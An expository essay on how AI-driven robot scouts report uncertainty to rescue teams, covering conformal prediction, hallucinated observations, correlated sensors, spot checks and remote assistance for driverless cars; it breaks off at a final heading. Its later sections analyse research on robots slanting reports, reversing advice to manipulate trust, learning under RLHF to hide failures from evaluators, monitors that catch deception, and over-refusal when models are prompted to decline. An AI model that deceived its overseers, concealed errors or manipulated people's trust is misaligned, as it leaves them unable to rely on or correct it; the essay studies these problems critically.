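A robot that identifies objects from camera images gives each possible label a score. The scores look like probabilities, but they may be badly off. Conformal prediction uses them to produce a set of labels that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version. For example, if a robot labels drums as water, solvent or fuel, and the team accepts an error rate α of 10%, the set should contain the right label about 90% of the time.

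1. The team collects drums with known contents that played no part in training the model, say n = 99.
2. For each drum, it computes a score: 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new drum, the robot reports every label with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

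If the model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to water, 0.30 to solvent and 0.10 to fuel for a new drum, the robot reports "water or solvent".

The set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. If the new drum comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. With a poor model, the sets have to be large to achieve this. In the worst case, the robot reports "water, solvent or fuel" for nearly every drum, which is true but doesn't narrow down what the drum contains.

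The guarantee is an average over all drums, which is a weakness when hazards are rare. If 90 drums in 100 hold water, a robot that reports "water" every time meets the 90% target and misses every hazard. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant that calibrates each class separately, which solves the problem if the team can find enough drums of solvent and fuel to calibrate on.

Even if the robot's sets are right 95% of the time, the risk in a building that it calls safe can also be higher than 5%. The guarantee allows five errors over 100 buildings. Suppose the robot reports "safe" for 40 buildings and "safe or dangerous" for the other 60. The second answer can't be wrong, so all five errors fall among the 40. The risk in those buildings is 12.5%, more than twice the human's threshold.

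Reliability is also harder to guarantee when a robot makes many linked judgements, as it does when exploring a building. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied simulated robots that follow written directions through scans of real buildings. The usual approach treats each step as a separate calibration example. On one benchmark, sets of moves designed to contain the right one 90% of the time did so only 85% to 89% of the time in new buildings, partly because each move changes what the robot sees next. Even if the sets did reach 90% at each step, and the errors were independent, every set along a ten-step route would contain the right move only 35% of the time.

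Their method gives each route a single score, taken from its worst step, so that the guarantee applies to the entire route. On the same benchmark, the sets then contained the right move in 94% to 99% of steps. The sets also grew; for one navigation model, the average size rose from 2.6 possible moves to 6.7.

A robot can use a large set as a signal to ask for help. The same model completed 71% of routes alone and 91% when it asked for help about a third of the time. The helper was a simulator that had the full map and never made a mistake. A human outside the building can't tell the robot what is in a drum, so for a scout a large set is better used as a reason for the robot to take a closer look or for the human to put on gear.

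### When the site differs from the calibration data

The argument about ranks requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. This may not hold when a robot is sent to a new site.

When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test routes at random from the same pool, the share of fully covered routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. That share fell below the target in all but one of the conditions they report when they calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones.

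In *CPNav*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a wider gap between calibration and use. They calibrated a robot on 500 simulated searches for household objects, then ran it in two real apartments. It found the object in 20 of 24 runs, compared with 16 of 24 without calibration, a difference that could be due to chance. They acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the simulated and real searches are exchangeable. They also set the accepted risk of failure for the real robot at 45%, so the guarantee was only 55%, which is low for a rescue team.

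Other fields have the same problem. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage met its target on images like those used for calibration but fell short when the images changed. The guarantee can also fail when diseases become more or less common. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested a 95% target in 100 environments with different mixtures of data. The standard method missed the target in a significant number of environments, while a version that adapts to the mixture met it in most.

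When a robot moves to a new site, the coverage of a fixed rule falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. *C-GRPO* (2026) derives a bound of this type for language models. In its tests, coverage stayed well above the minimum implied by the bound, even on questions far from the calibration data. The bound is of little use on arrival at a building, because nobody there knows the distance.

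A small distance can also matter. When the detector clogs, 8 buildings in every 100 move from "dangerous, with an alarm" to "dangerous, with a clear reading", a distance of 0.08. The accuracy of the robot's verdicts falls from 90% to 82%, which is the full loss that the bound allows, but the risk after a clear reading more than quadruples.

The paper on medical images recommends recalibrating with new data from each place of use. Rescuers could do this by wearing gear in the first buildings of every new site, whatever the robot reports, and recording what they find.

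### Reports that go out of date

A correct report can become wrong before the human acts on it. A household robot's map can also become outdated. Kolb and colleagues measure the error of their robot's own map separately from the robot's errors about the person, because a robot with a poor map "may misinform people".

Suppose a clean building has a 1% chance per hour of a new leak. After a clear reading from a healthy detector, the risk t hours later is

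1 − 0.973 × 0.99^t

The chance that the report is wrong passes 5% after about 2 hours and 23 minutes. The robot could send this limit with its report, for example "clear at 14:10, scan again after 16:30", so that the human doesn't have to guess how quickly the information ages. The weak point is the 1% figure, which somebody has to estimate. An aftershock or a burst pipe can also make the report worthless in seconds, so a second rule should cancel all earlier clear reports after any such event.

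New information does not always replace the old. In the simulated hospital that Teymoorianfard and colleagues built, records conflicted, and robots had to apply rules such as letting a newer document override an older one. Their protocol got the robots to share more of what they knew. But among the teams that still decided wrongly, the proportion that ignored evidence a teammate had reported rose from 28% to 55%. The researchers attribute the rise to misleading notes and conflicting records that came into the discussion with the useful facts.

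### Descriptions of things that are not there

A vision-language model can also report something that no sensor recorded. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of an elderly person who asks a household robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never been in the bathroom, but it answers that the floor is dry.

When 50 people wrote 500 questions for a robot about videos of homes, about a third of the questions lacked the context needed for an answer. The researchers then tested models on 1,636 questions that a robot should decline and 1,636 that it could answer. The table shows how often each model declined when it should have.

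| | All questions to decline | Questions about information the robot never had |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 3% |

The last column is the most similar to the bathroom floor case. The models differ so much in that column that a team could reduce the problem considerably just by testing several before choosing one.

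Robots do no better when they receive instructions instead of questions. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, paired 1,250 images from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none. The best model declined 39% of them, and a model made for planning robot actions declined 16.5%. GPT-5.4's most common failure was picking one of several possible objects without asking, which it did in 964 cases. It treated an uncertain object as confirmed in 702 cases and invented one in 430. More reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 models decline less often. Stronger models have appeared since both tests, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

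Poor evidence may be more dangerous than no evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that models tend to decline when an image or text is missing, but try to interpret one that is degraded or contradictory. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), which used views with hidden objects or misleading perspective, no model both declined more than 55% of the difficult cases and was justified in more than 55% of its refusals. A scout's camera will often produce images like these in smoke or dust.

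Telling a model that it may decline can make it decline more often, including when it should answer. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, instructions and examples raised the robot planner's rate of declining from 18% to 94%. But every instruction in that test called for declining, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. Wu, Zhou and colleagues included answerable questions and found that a short prompt raised one small model's rate of declining from 29% to 76%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 57%, and its score for correct answers fell from 63% to 46%.

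After extra training, the same model declined 83% of the questions it should have. This result was even more misleading, because the model did equally well when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. It had learned which wordings tend to go with unanswerable questions. That cannot help a robot answer a question about the bathroom floor, because the question is worded the same whether or not the robot has been in the bathroom.

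*HEAL* (2025) deletes an object from the description of a scene and checks whether the model still refers to it. A rescue team could similarly test its robot in advance by asking about a drum that the team knows is absent.

On site, ordinary software could block any statement about a room that the robot has not entered, and attach an image and a time to every other statement. This would have stopped the answer about the bathroom, but the robot could still misread a real image. Among the simulated robot teams of Teymoorianfard and colleagues, an invented fact or a misread image led to 7% to 19% of decisions in the household tasks when the robots talked freely, and 6% to 12% under the protocol. Discussion helped somewhat, but it cannot correct an observation that was wrong from the start.

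### When a second sensor is a second witness

A human who cannot see the robot's data can still ask for another source. This helps less if the robot and the other source fail for the same reasons.

Suppose the robot carries two chemical detectors. It believes that each catches 90% of dangers and that their errors are independent, so when both read clear, it reports a risk of 0.3%. But the first detector actually catches only 50% of dangers.

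| Second detector | Reported risk after two clear readings | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Different technology, catches 90% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Same type, with the same faults | 0.3% | 12.2% |

If the second detector uses a different technology, the robot's report is too optimistic, but going in without gear is the right decision. If the second detector is a copy of the first, adding it leaves the true risk unchanged but cuts the reported risk to a ninth of what it was.

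Disagreements between two different detectors can also reveal a fault. If both are healthy, each will give about 9 alarms across 100 buildings that the other doesn't. If the first is clogged, it will give about 8 such alarms and the second about 16. A person can keep this tally without understanding either sensor. The imbalance shows that one of the detectors needs testing, but not which one is at fault, since the second might be giving more false alarms.

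Two robots that run the same perception model are closer to two copies of one detector than to two witnesses. If the model has learned to associate blue drums with water, both robots will label a blue drum of solvent as water. Let m be the probability that one robot misses a danger and ρ the correlation between the two robots' misses. The probability that both miss it is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.1, the chance that both robots miss the label is 1% if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss together. Sending the second robot to a different side of the drum should lower the correlation, because it may see a label that the first one couldn't. Giving the second robot a different model or kind of sensor should lower it further.

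Majority voting has the same requirement, since it improves accuracy when the voters are independent and each is right more often than not. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues enlarged their teams from three robots to five and seven, accuracy barely changed for one model and fell for two others. The robots also had trouble sharing what they knew, so the result can't be attributed to shared perception errors alone, but it does show that adding robots doesn't substitute for adding independent evidence.

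### Spot checks

The most dependable check is to verify some of the robot's reports. For example, a human in protective gear could enter buildings the robot called clear and test the air with a separate hand-held detector.

If 100 independent checks of a robot's reports find no error, the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no error in 100 checks is (1 − p)^100, which falls to about 5% when p is 0.03. For other numbers of checks, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

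To show that the risk after a clear reading is below the 5% threshold, the team needs 59 checks that find no danger. Even a healthy detector, with its 2.7% risk, would pass this test only about one time in five. A fairer plan allows for some errors. For example, finding one danger in 93 checks supports the same conclusion.

Checking the robot's reports is less of a burden than it appears, because a sensible human without a robot wears gear in every building anyway. A team that does the same while it checks is no worse off than it would be without a robot, and only delays the benefit of having one. Since 74% of readings are clear, checking 59 clear readings takes about 80 buildings.

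The team has to choose the buildings at random. If it checks only the ones easy to reach, it learns nothing about the cellars. The checks must also be recent, because good results from Monday don't show that a detector still works after getting wet on Tuesday. And the hand-held detector should work differently from the robot's, or the check will repeat the error it is meant to find.

### Replaying the log

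If the robot stores its raw readings and images with their times, someone else can later work out what it should have reported. They might find that it described something it had no image of, or that it reported "clear" based on a four-hour-old reading. An engineer can also run the stored images through a different model and look for disagreements.

Logs are most useful when combined with known outcomes. Suppose the team has confirmed that 20 buildings contained chemicals, and the log shows an alarm in only 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of dangers would miss 10 or more of 20 less than once in 100,000 times. The engineer can correct the detection rate the robot uses from 90% to about 50%. The robot then reports a 12% risk after a clear reading, and the human keeps the gear on. The total loss per 100 buildings falls from 218 to 100, even though the detector is still clogged.

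The replay needs those confirmed outcomes because a broken detector's log still looks consistent. The log has a reading of "clear" for every building the robot called clear, so a reader who hasn't checked any of the buildings will conclude that the robot was right.

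## Reports slanted by the robot's objective

The robot with the clogged detector reported exactly what it believed. A robot with working sensors can also mislead the human if its designers reward it for something other than what the human cares about.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, score each partner in a search mission by

reward = −(weight on health × health lost) − (weight on time × time lost)

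and let the human and the robot have different weights. In the running example, the human counts an unprotected entry into a dangerous building as 20 lost minutes. A robot built mainly for speed might count it as 5.

The different weights lead to conflict only when the robot is unsure which buildings are dangerous. If it knows for certain, both partners want gear in those buildings and nowhere else, because even 5 minutes is more than the 1 minute the gear takes. If it is unsure, the human should wear gear whenever the risk is above 5%, but by the robot's weights gear is worthwhile only above 20%.

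### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, the receiver cannot check it, and nothing binds the sender to tell the truth. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied a sender who knows something that a receiver needs for a decision. The receiver knows how the sender's interests differ from its own and interprets each message accordingly. In their model, the sender can convey only broad categories, which get broader as the interests diverge, until the sender can convey nothing.

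Suppose the robot's scans sort 100 buildings into three levels of risk, and both partners know how common each level is.

| Robot's probability of danger | Buildings at site 1 | Buildings at site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | 50 |
| 12% | 10 | 30 |
| High (87% at site 1, 77% at site 2) | 20 | 20 |

In the first two rows, the robot does better if the human skips the gear, but the human should skip it only in the first. The robot therefore cannot credibly tell the human which of those two rows applies, because in either one it would send whichever message gets the human to go in unprotected. It can only say "safe" for both and "dangerous" for the third.

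At site 1, 3.25% of the buildings that the robot calls safe are dangerous, so the human goes in without gear. The total loss is 72, compared with 58 if the robot reported its probabilities honestly and 100 without a robot. At site 2, the share is 5.75%, so the human wears gear everywhere and the robot's reports are useless. The loss by the robot's own weights is then also 100, compared with 55 if its reports were honest. The robot would therefore gain from reporting honestly if it could prove that it was doing so.

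### Committing to a slanted rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) assumes that the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will report in each situation, and that the receiver knows the rule. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) identifies this commitment as the assumption that separates that model from its own. This is a strong assumption for a human adviser, who can always change their mind. It is more plausible for a robot, whose reporting rule is software, as long as the human it reports to can learn the rule and nobody changes it during the mission.

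Suppose the robot can see for certain whether each building is dangerous, and gains whenever the human skips the gear, whatever the danger. As cheap talk, its reports would be worthless, because it would call every building safe. With commitment, it can do better. It calls every clean building "safe", and also a fraction x of the dangerous ones. The human goes in without gear as long as

P(danger | "safe") = 0.2x / (0.2x + 0.8) ≤ 0.05

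which holds for x up to 0.04/0.19, or about 21%.

| Dangerous buildings called "safe" | Risk after "safe" | Entries without gear, per 100 buildings | Human's loss per building |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2.4% | 82 | 0.58 |
| 21% | 5.0% | 84 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 7.0% | 0 | 1.0 |

At 21%, a fully rational human who knows the rule still follows a "safe" report, because doing so is no worse than ignoring it. But the human's loss is 1.0, the same as with no robot, compared with 0.2 if the robot is fully honest. The robot gains about four extra entries without gear per 100 buildings, and the human no longer benefits from its information.

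Accuracy figures would not reveal the slant. This robot reports correctly on 96% of buildings, while the honest robot with the imperfect detector reports correctly on 90%. Yet the human loses 100 per 100 buildings with the slanted robot and 66 with the honest one, because all of the slanted robot's errors are missed dangers.

The human team can respond by announcing a commitment of its own, such as wearing gear unless the risk that a building the robot calls safe is dangerous is at most 1%. The robot can then call only 4% of dangerous buildings safe, and the human's loss falls to about 0.35. The team has to keep to this standard even when the risk is 3% and skipping the gear would save time. It also has to verify that the risk is below 1%, which takes about 300 random spot checks without an error.

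If the human wrongly believes the robot is honest, the robot has no reason to stop at 21%. It can call every building safe, which raises the human's loss to 4.0.

### A robot that expects disobedience

A robot can also slant its advice when both partners want the same outcome, if it predicts that the human will not follow the advice. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a search of 15 sites in which a robot recommends wearing protective gear or leaving it off. The human follows the recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, which rises and falls with the robot's record. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what happens otherwise:

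- Under "disuse", the human ignores the robot and relies on an earlier, less accurate estimate of the danger.
- Under "reverse psychology", the human does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Suppose trust is 0.33 and the robot calculates that the human should wear gear. If the human reacts with reverse psychology, they will wear gear 33% of the time when the robot recommends it and 67% of the time when the robot recommends against it. The robot therefore recommends no gear, even though it calculated that the human should wear it.

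Reversing a recommendation also lowers trust further, because the human judges each recommendation by whether it matched the actual danger, and a reversed one usually counts as a failure. The human then disobeys more reliably, which serves the robot's objective. In the simulation, a failure also moved trust about twice as far as a success did, so from neutral trust the robot could make the human predictable faster by lowering trust than by raising it. The robot therefore reversed its advice even when trust was slightly above 0.5.

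To fix this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its recommendation matched the actual danger. The bonus shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last, while using gear needlessly loses 44 points. The table gives the results for an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| What the robot assumes a distrustful human does | Robot's reward | Score if the human does the opposite | Score if the human uses own judgement | Final trust |
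|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | Mission only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| The opposite | Mission and trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Uses own judgement | Mission only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

In most situations, the bonus stopped the robot from reversing its advice, but it failed at the last site, where the robot had no later trust to gain. Changing the robot's assumption about the human worked better. A robot that assumed the human would use their own judgement never reversed its advice, even without the bonus. It did badly only if the human really was contrary.

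Guo and colleagues cite psychological research in which people sometimes did the opposite of what another person wanted, but did not test how people react to a robot. Low trust may not even lead to disobedience. The military students who searched buildings with a simulated robot followed one version of it more often than the other, even though they trusted that version less.

### Does a reward for trust encourage flattery?

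The bonus in the simulation depends on the actual danger rather than the human's opinion, so it does not reward flattery. But it rewards advice that matches the actual state, which is the wrong thing to reward when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. In the safer district, an alarm means a 15.5% chance of chemicals, so the human should wear gear, but "no gear" will match the building's actual state 84.5% of the time. If the human follows the robot's advice, a bonus worth more than about 3 minutes would make the robot recommend "no gear". The simulation was unlikely to reveal this problem because its gear was worth wearing only above a 47% risk, so the better action nearly always matched the likelier state.

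A bonus based on how much people say they trust the robot would be riskier. In the drone experiment by Bhat and colleagues, people trusted the drone more when it adopted their priorities. They also felt that they performed better with it, but performance did not improve significantly. Another version of the drone learned people's priorities but kept its own when making recommendations, and people trusted it hardly more than a drone that learned nothing. Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices with every version. If so, the drone that adopted people's priorities gained trust by recommending what they were going to do anyway, and a robot rewarded for trust would learn to do the same.

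A robot can adopt a person's priorities without flattering them, since the human is entitled to decide how much risk to accept. It becomes flattery when the robot also changes what it reports about the danger. The drone's display kept the danger estimate separate from the recommendation by showing them side by side. A team that wants to reward a robot for being trusted could let that reward affect only its recommendations, and score its probability estimates only on accuracy.

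### Training a robot to look successful

A robot can learn to please people even if nobody rewards it for being trusted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one. The system learns a scoring function from these choices and then trains to get high scores. The standard method assumes that the evaluators saw everything that happened.

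Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when they did not. An evaluator who sees only part of an attempt has to judge it by what they think happened:

apparent value = average of the true values of everything that may have happened, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs

The evaluator is more likely to choose the attempt that appears more valuable, so training favours whatever looks best. In the paper's main example, a software assistant learns to hide error messages after a failed installation. A scout could learn to hide errors in the same way if its trainers read only its log.

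Suppose the robot comes to a jammed door. If it forces the door, it has a 50% chance of getting in, which is worth 2, and a 50% chance of wrecking the door, which is worth −3. If it leaves the damage out of its log, the failure is worth −4 instead, because the next person arrives unprepared. Leaving the door alone is worth 0 and also produces a blank log. The trainer who reads a blank log suspects to some degree that it hides a failure.

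| What the robot does | True value | Apparent value, 20% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door alone | 0 | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| Forces it and logs failures | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Forces it and hides failures | −1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

With a trusting trainer, the robot learns the worst behaviour. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the robot scores higher because its behaviour leads the evaluator to overestimate it more. With a suspicious trainer, the robot learns to force the door and log every failure, although it should have left the door alone. This is overjustification, in which the robot gives up real value to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser proving that they worked last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

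They prove that at least one of the two must occur under these conditions:

- What the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness.
- The system has unlimited comparisons to learn from.
- The behaviour that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best.

In the door example, leaving the door alone produces the same log as a hidden failure, so it never looks best to trainers, however suspicious they are. Telling trainers to be more sceptical would only replace one fault with the other, but a camera pointed at the door would remove both.

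The problem would also disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, because their guesses would then be right on average. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since the purpose of the feedback is to find out whether the behaviour is good.

### Correcting for what the trainer could not see

If designers know what evaluators believe, they can take those beliefs into account when interpreting the feedback. In an early experiment on learning from feedback, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating people's approval as approval of what they thought they saw, so the system would learn that people like grasping rather than hovering.

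The feedback may still be ambiguous. If the trainer is 20% suspicious and rates a blank log at −0.8, the designer knows only that

0.8 × value of leaving the door alone + 0.2 × value of a hidden failure = −0.8

Values of 0 and −4 fit, but so do −1 and 0, which would make hidden failures harmless. The designer can tell which pair is right if the trainer also rates a blank log from a robot that had no means of forcing doors. That rating gives the designer the first value, from which they can work out the second. Lang and Forré prove more generally that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur. Their paper is theoretical, and designers would still need to find out what real evaluators believe.

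In four small simulated tests by Lang and colleagues, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback had left the answer ambiguous.

Another approach is to have something else read the complete record. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the earlier result as an inequality. Call the gap between apparent and true value the evaluation error. If a worse behaviour looks best, then

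its evaluation error − the best behaviour's evaluation error ≥ the true value lost

For the robot that hides failures from a trusting trainer, the left side is 1.6 − (−0.8) = 2.4, and the true value lost is 1.

Li and colleagues add a monitor, which searches the full record for deception, and a verifier, which checks the monitor's claims and penalises the system when it confirms them. They prove that the system no longer gains from deception if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds the left side of the inequality. Hidden failures happen in half of the attempts on the door, so a penalty of more than 4.8 for each hidden failure is certain to be enough. An imperfect verifier also works if its errors are small enough that true claims still score higher than false ones and the penalty remains large enough.

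The method was tested with small language models on role-playing, search and shopping tasks. It reduced deception in role-playing by 26% more than the best alternative, and improved honest task success by up to 39.8%. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the model it watched. But penalising deception does not remove overjustification. The robot at the jammed door would still force the door and log its failures honestly, because that looks better to the trainer than a blank log. The monitor also needs a record that the robot cannot edit.

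A trainer who sees the whole report can still misjudge its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from the one Lang and colleagues describe, and argues that training should take into account how people fare after they act on what the system told them. A human who waits until after leaving the building to rate the robot's report of "safe" knows whether it was true, not only how helpful it sounded at the door.

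### Has this happened with real people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people who had limited time rather than a limited view. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check a language model's answer to a question about a long text, and ten programming students had ten minutes to check a program. People approved the models' work more often after RLHF, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

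These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive, and they doubt the experimental setup more than the possibility of the effect. The theory shows that training on a partial view can reward misleading behaviour, but the original experiments are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

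### When a helpful robot hides information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* shows that a robot with exactly the same goals as a human sometimes has a reason to hide information from that human. In these games, the human and the robot receive the same reward, but each may see things the other cannot. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but left the human better informed.

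A shared goal removes the assistant's reason to hide errors. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, the human should not run the experiment, because it would lose 0.5 on average. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. RLHF, by contrast, taught the earlier assistant to hide its error messages.

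The paper finds three reasons for interference that remain.

An assistant may hide options from a human to pass on what only it knows. Suppose a human sees a list of ten software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If the assistant cannot send messages, its best choice is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Similarly, a scout could hide the doors to contaminated rooms on the human's map. This reason for hiding options disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can communicate freely and the human understands it.

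An assistant may mislead a human to find out what the human prefers. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers that differ only in a detail the human hardly cares about. The assistant makes one of them look like a different type, to learn which type the human prefers for later jobs. The assistant no longer has this reason to mislead if both sides can tell each other what they know.

**Simplifying a choice.** A human must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, whose average value is 4. The human chooses the better setting with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−difference in value)).

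| What the human reads | Wrong choices | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 13.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary does only slightly better than the manual, because most of the extra mistakes people make with the manual happen when little is at stake. The formula also leaves out the manual's length. People in this model make mistakes because the options are close in value, not because they have too much to read, so the result is weak support for keeping messages short.

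In a simulated game, a human chose among five products after seeing half of what determined each one's value. The assistant saw the other half for some products and could hide any product from the human. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for the human. When the human chose more carefully, hiding products also made less use of what the human knew, so the assistant did best by hiding fewer. An assistant with no private information gained nothing by hiding products.

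Whether hiding something misleads the human depends on whether they know the assistant's policy. A human who knows that the list contains only compatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. The paper proves that at least one optimal pair of policies never reduces the human's information, provided the human takes the assistant's whole policy into account. It also shows that a human who knows the policy can keep well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes, which is why it avoids the word "deception". A scout that hides doors without saying so can mislead the human, who may think that there is nothing behind the blank stretch of wall.

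### Omissions and white lies

The case for benevolent omission is easy to make in the running example. Suppose that after a clear reading, an anxious human would put the gear on needlessly if told "2.7%" but would go in unprotected if told "no gear needed". Leaving out the number then saves an average of about 28 seconds.

A rival may also hear the robot's report. Mattsson and colleagues describe two rivals who each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they choose the same place. If only one of them learns where it is, that person's average share rises from a half to three quarters. If both learn, it stays at a half. So a robot that announces the location on an open radio channel does not help its partner. In another of their games, the adviser helps by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing everything.

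One objection is that the robot may not know what the human has at stake. A person with damaged lungs might count an unprotected entry into a dangerous building as 40 lost minutes, and should then wear gear whenever the risk is above 2.5%. The number the robot left out would have changed that person's decision. The human also cannot tell whether the robot left it out to spare them worry or to save time, since it would say "no gear needed" in either case.

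Making the robot's policy public can address both objections. A team can agree beforehand that the robot will leave out risks below 3% unless someone asks for them, and the person with damaged lungs can ask. The paper on observation interference similarly suggests that systems could show when they are withholding information and let users override this.

A white lie has no such answer, because it works only if the human does not know the robot's policy. Suppose a human in the safer district ignores alarms when the robot puts the risk at 15.5%. The robot could say "70%" to get them to wear gear, which would save an average of 2.1 minutes per alarm. But out of 116 alarms, the human would expect about 81 dangerous buildings and find 18. They would soon discount the robot's numbers, including a true 70%. Warning them in advance to expect false alarms is more likely to keep working.

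A white lie at the last building of a mission can still damage trust in the robot, because people will usually rely on it again and they tell their colleagues how far they trust it. A defender of white lies could argue that some emergencies happen only once, so there is no later trust to lose. The simulated robot followed the same reasoning when it went back to reversing its advice at the last site.

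Some white lies are meant to protect feelings. Suppose the robot finds the body of a rescuer's colleague in a back room while the rescuer is still inside an unstable building. The robot could say it hasn't reached that room yet, to keep the rescuer focused on getting out. But the rescuer may then go and search the room. The robot could instead say, "I'll report on the back room when you're outside," which withholds the news without creating a false belief. The rescuer may still guess the truth, unless the team agreed before the mission that the robot would hold back all news of casualties until everyone was out.

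## Where people already depend on a machine's report

When a driverless car's software cannot work out what is in front of the car, it can send a request for help to a remote worker. The car has cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, but the worker may be in another state or country and sees only what the car sends. Rescue organisations at the World Trade Center had several people check any finding, whereas the remote worker may have to answer alone while traffic goes past.

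### Remote staff and driverless cars

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The replies appear in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Remote staff generally give advice or approval, while the car's software steers, brakes and accelerates. Tesla's staff, however, can also take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

The other companies differ slightly in how they separate advice from control. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks request help with situations such as an unusual road closure, and act on the advice only if the software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's staff can suggest a driving choice or approve one that the vehicle proposes, but the software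 can still reject, adjust or delay it.

Waymo's agents see live video from the car's outside cameras and can choose a lane or propose a path. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. Figures from Waymo (2026) put an upper limit on how much time its agents could spend on each ride. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride if none is ever idle. The cars drive about 10 miles for each ride, so if each agent watches one car at a time, nobody is watching for most of the journey. The car's software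 therefore has to detect when it needs help.

The video also arrives late. Waymo told Markey that the average one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 milliseconds for its staff in the Philippines. A car at 25 miles per hour travels about 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for remote advice.

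Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the car's sensors can detect the danger. If a remote worker approves a path through a wall, the lidar shows the wall. The safeguard is weaker when the software requests help with something its sensors could not resolve, because it then has little to check the answer against.

### The school bus in Austin

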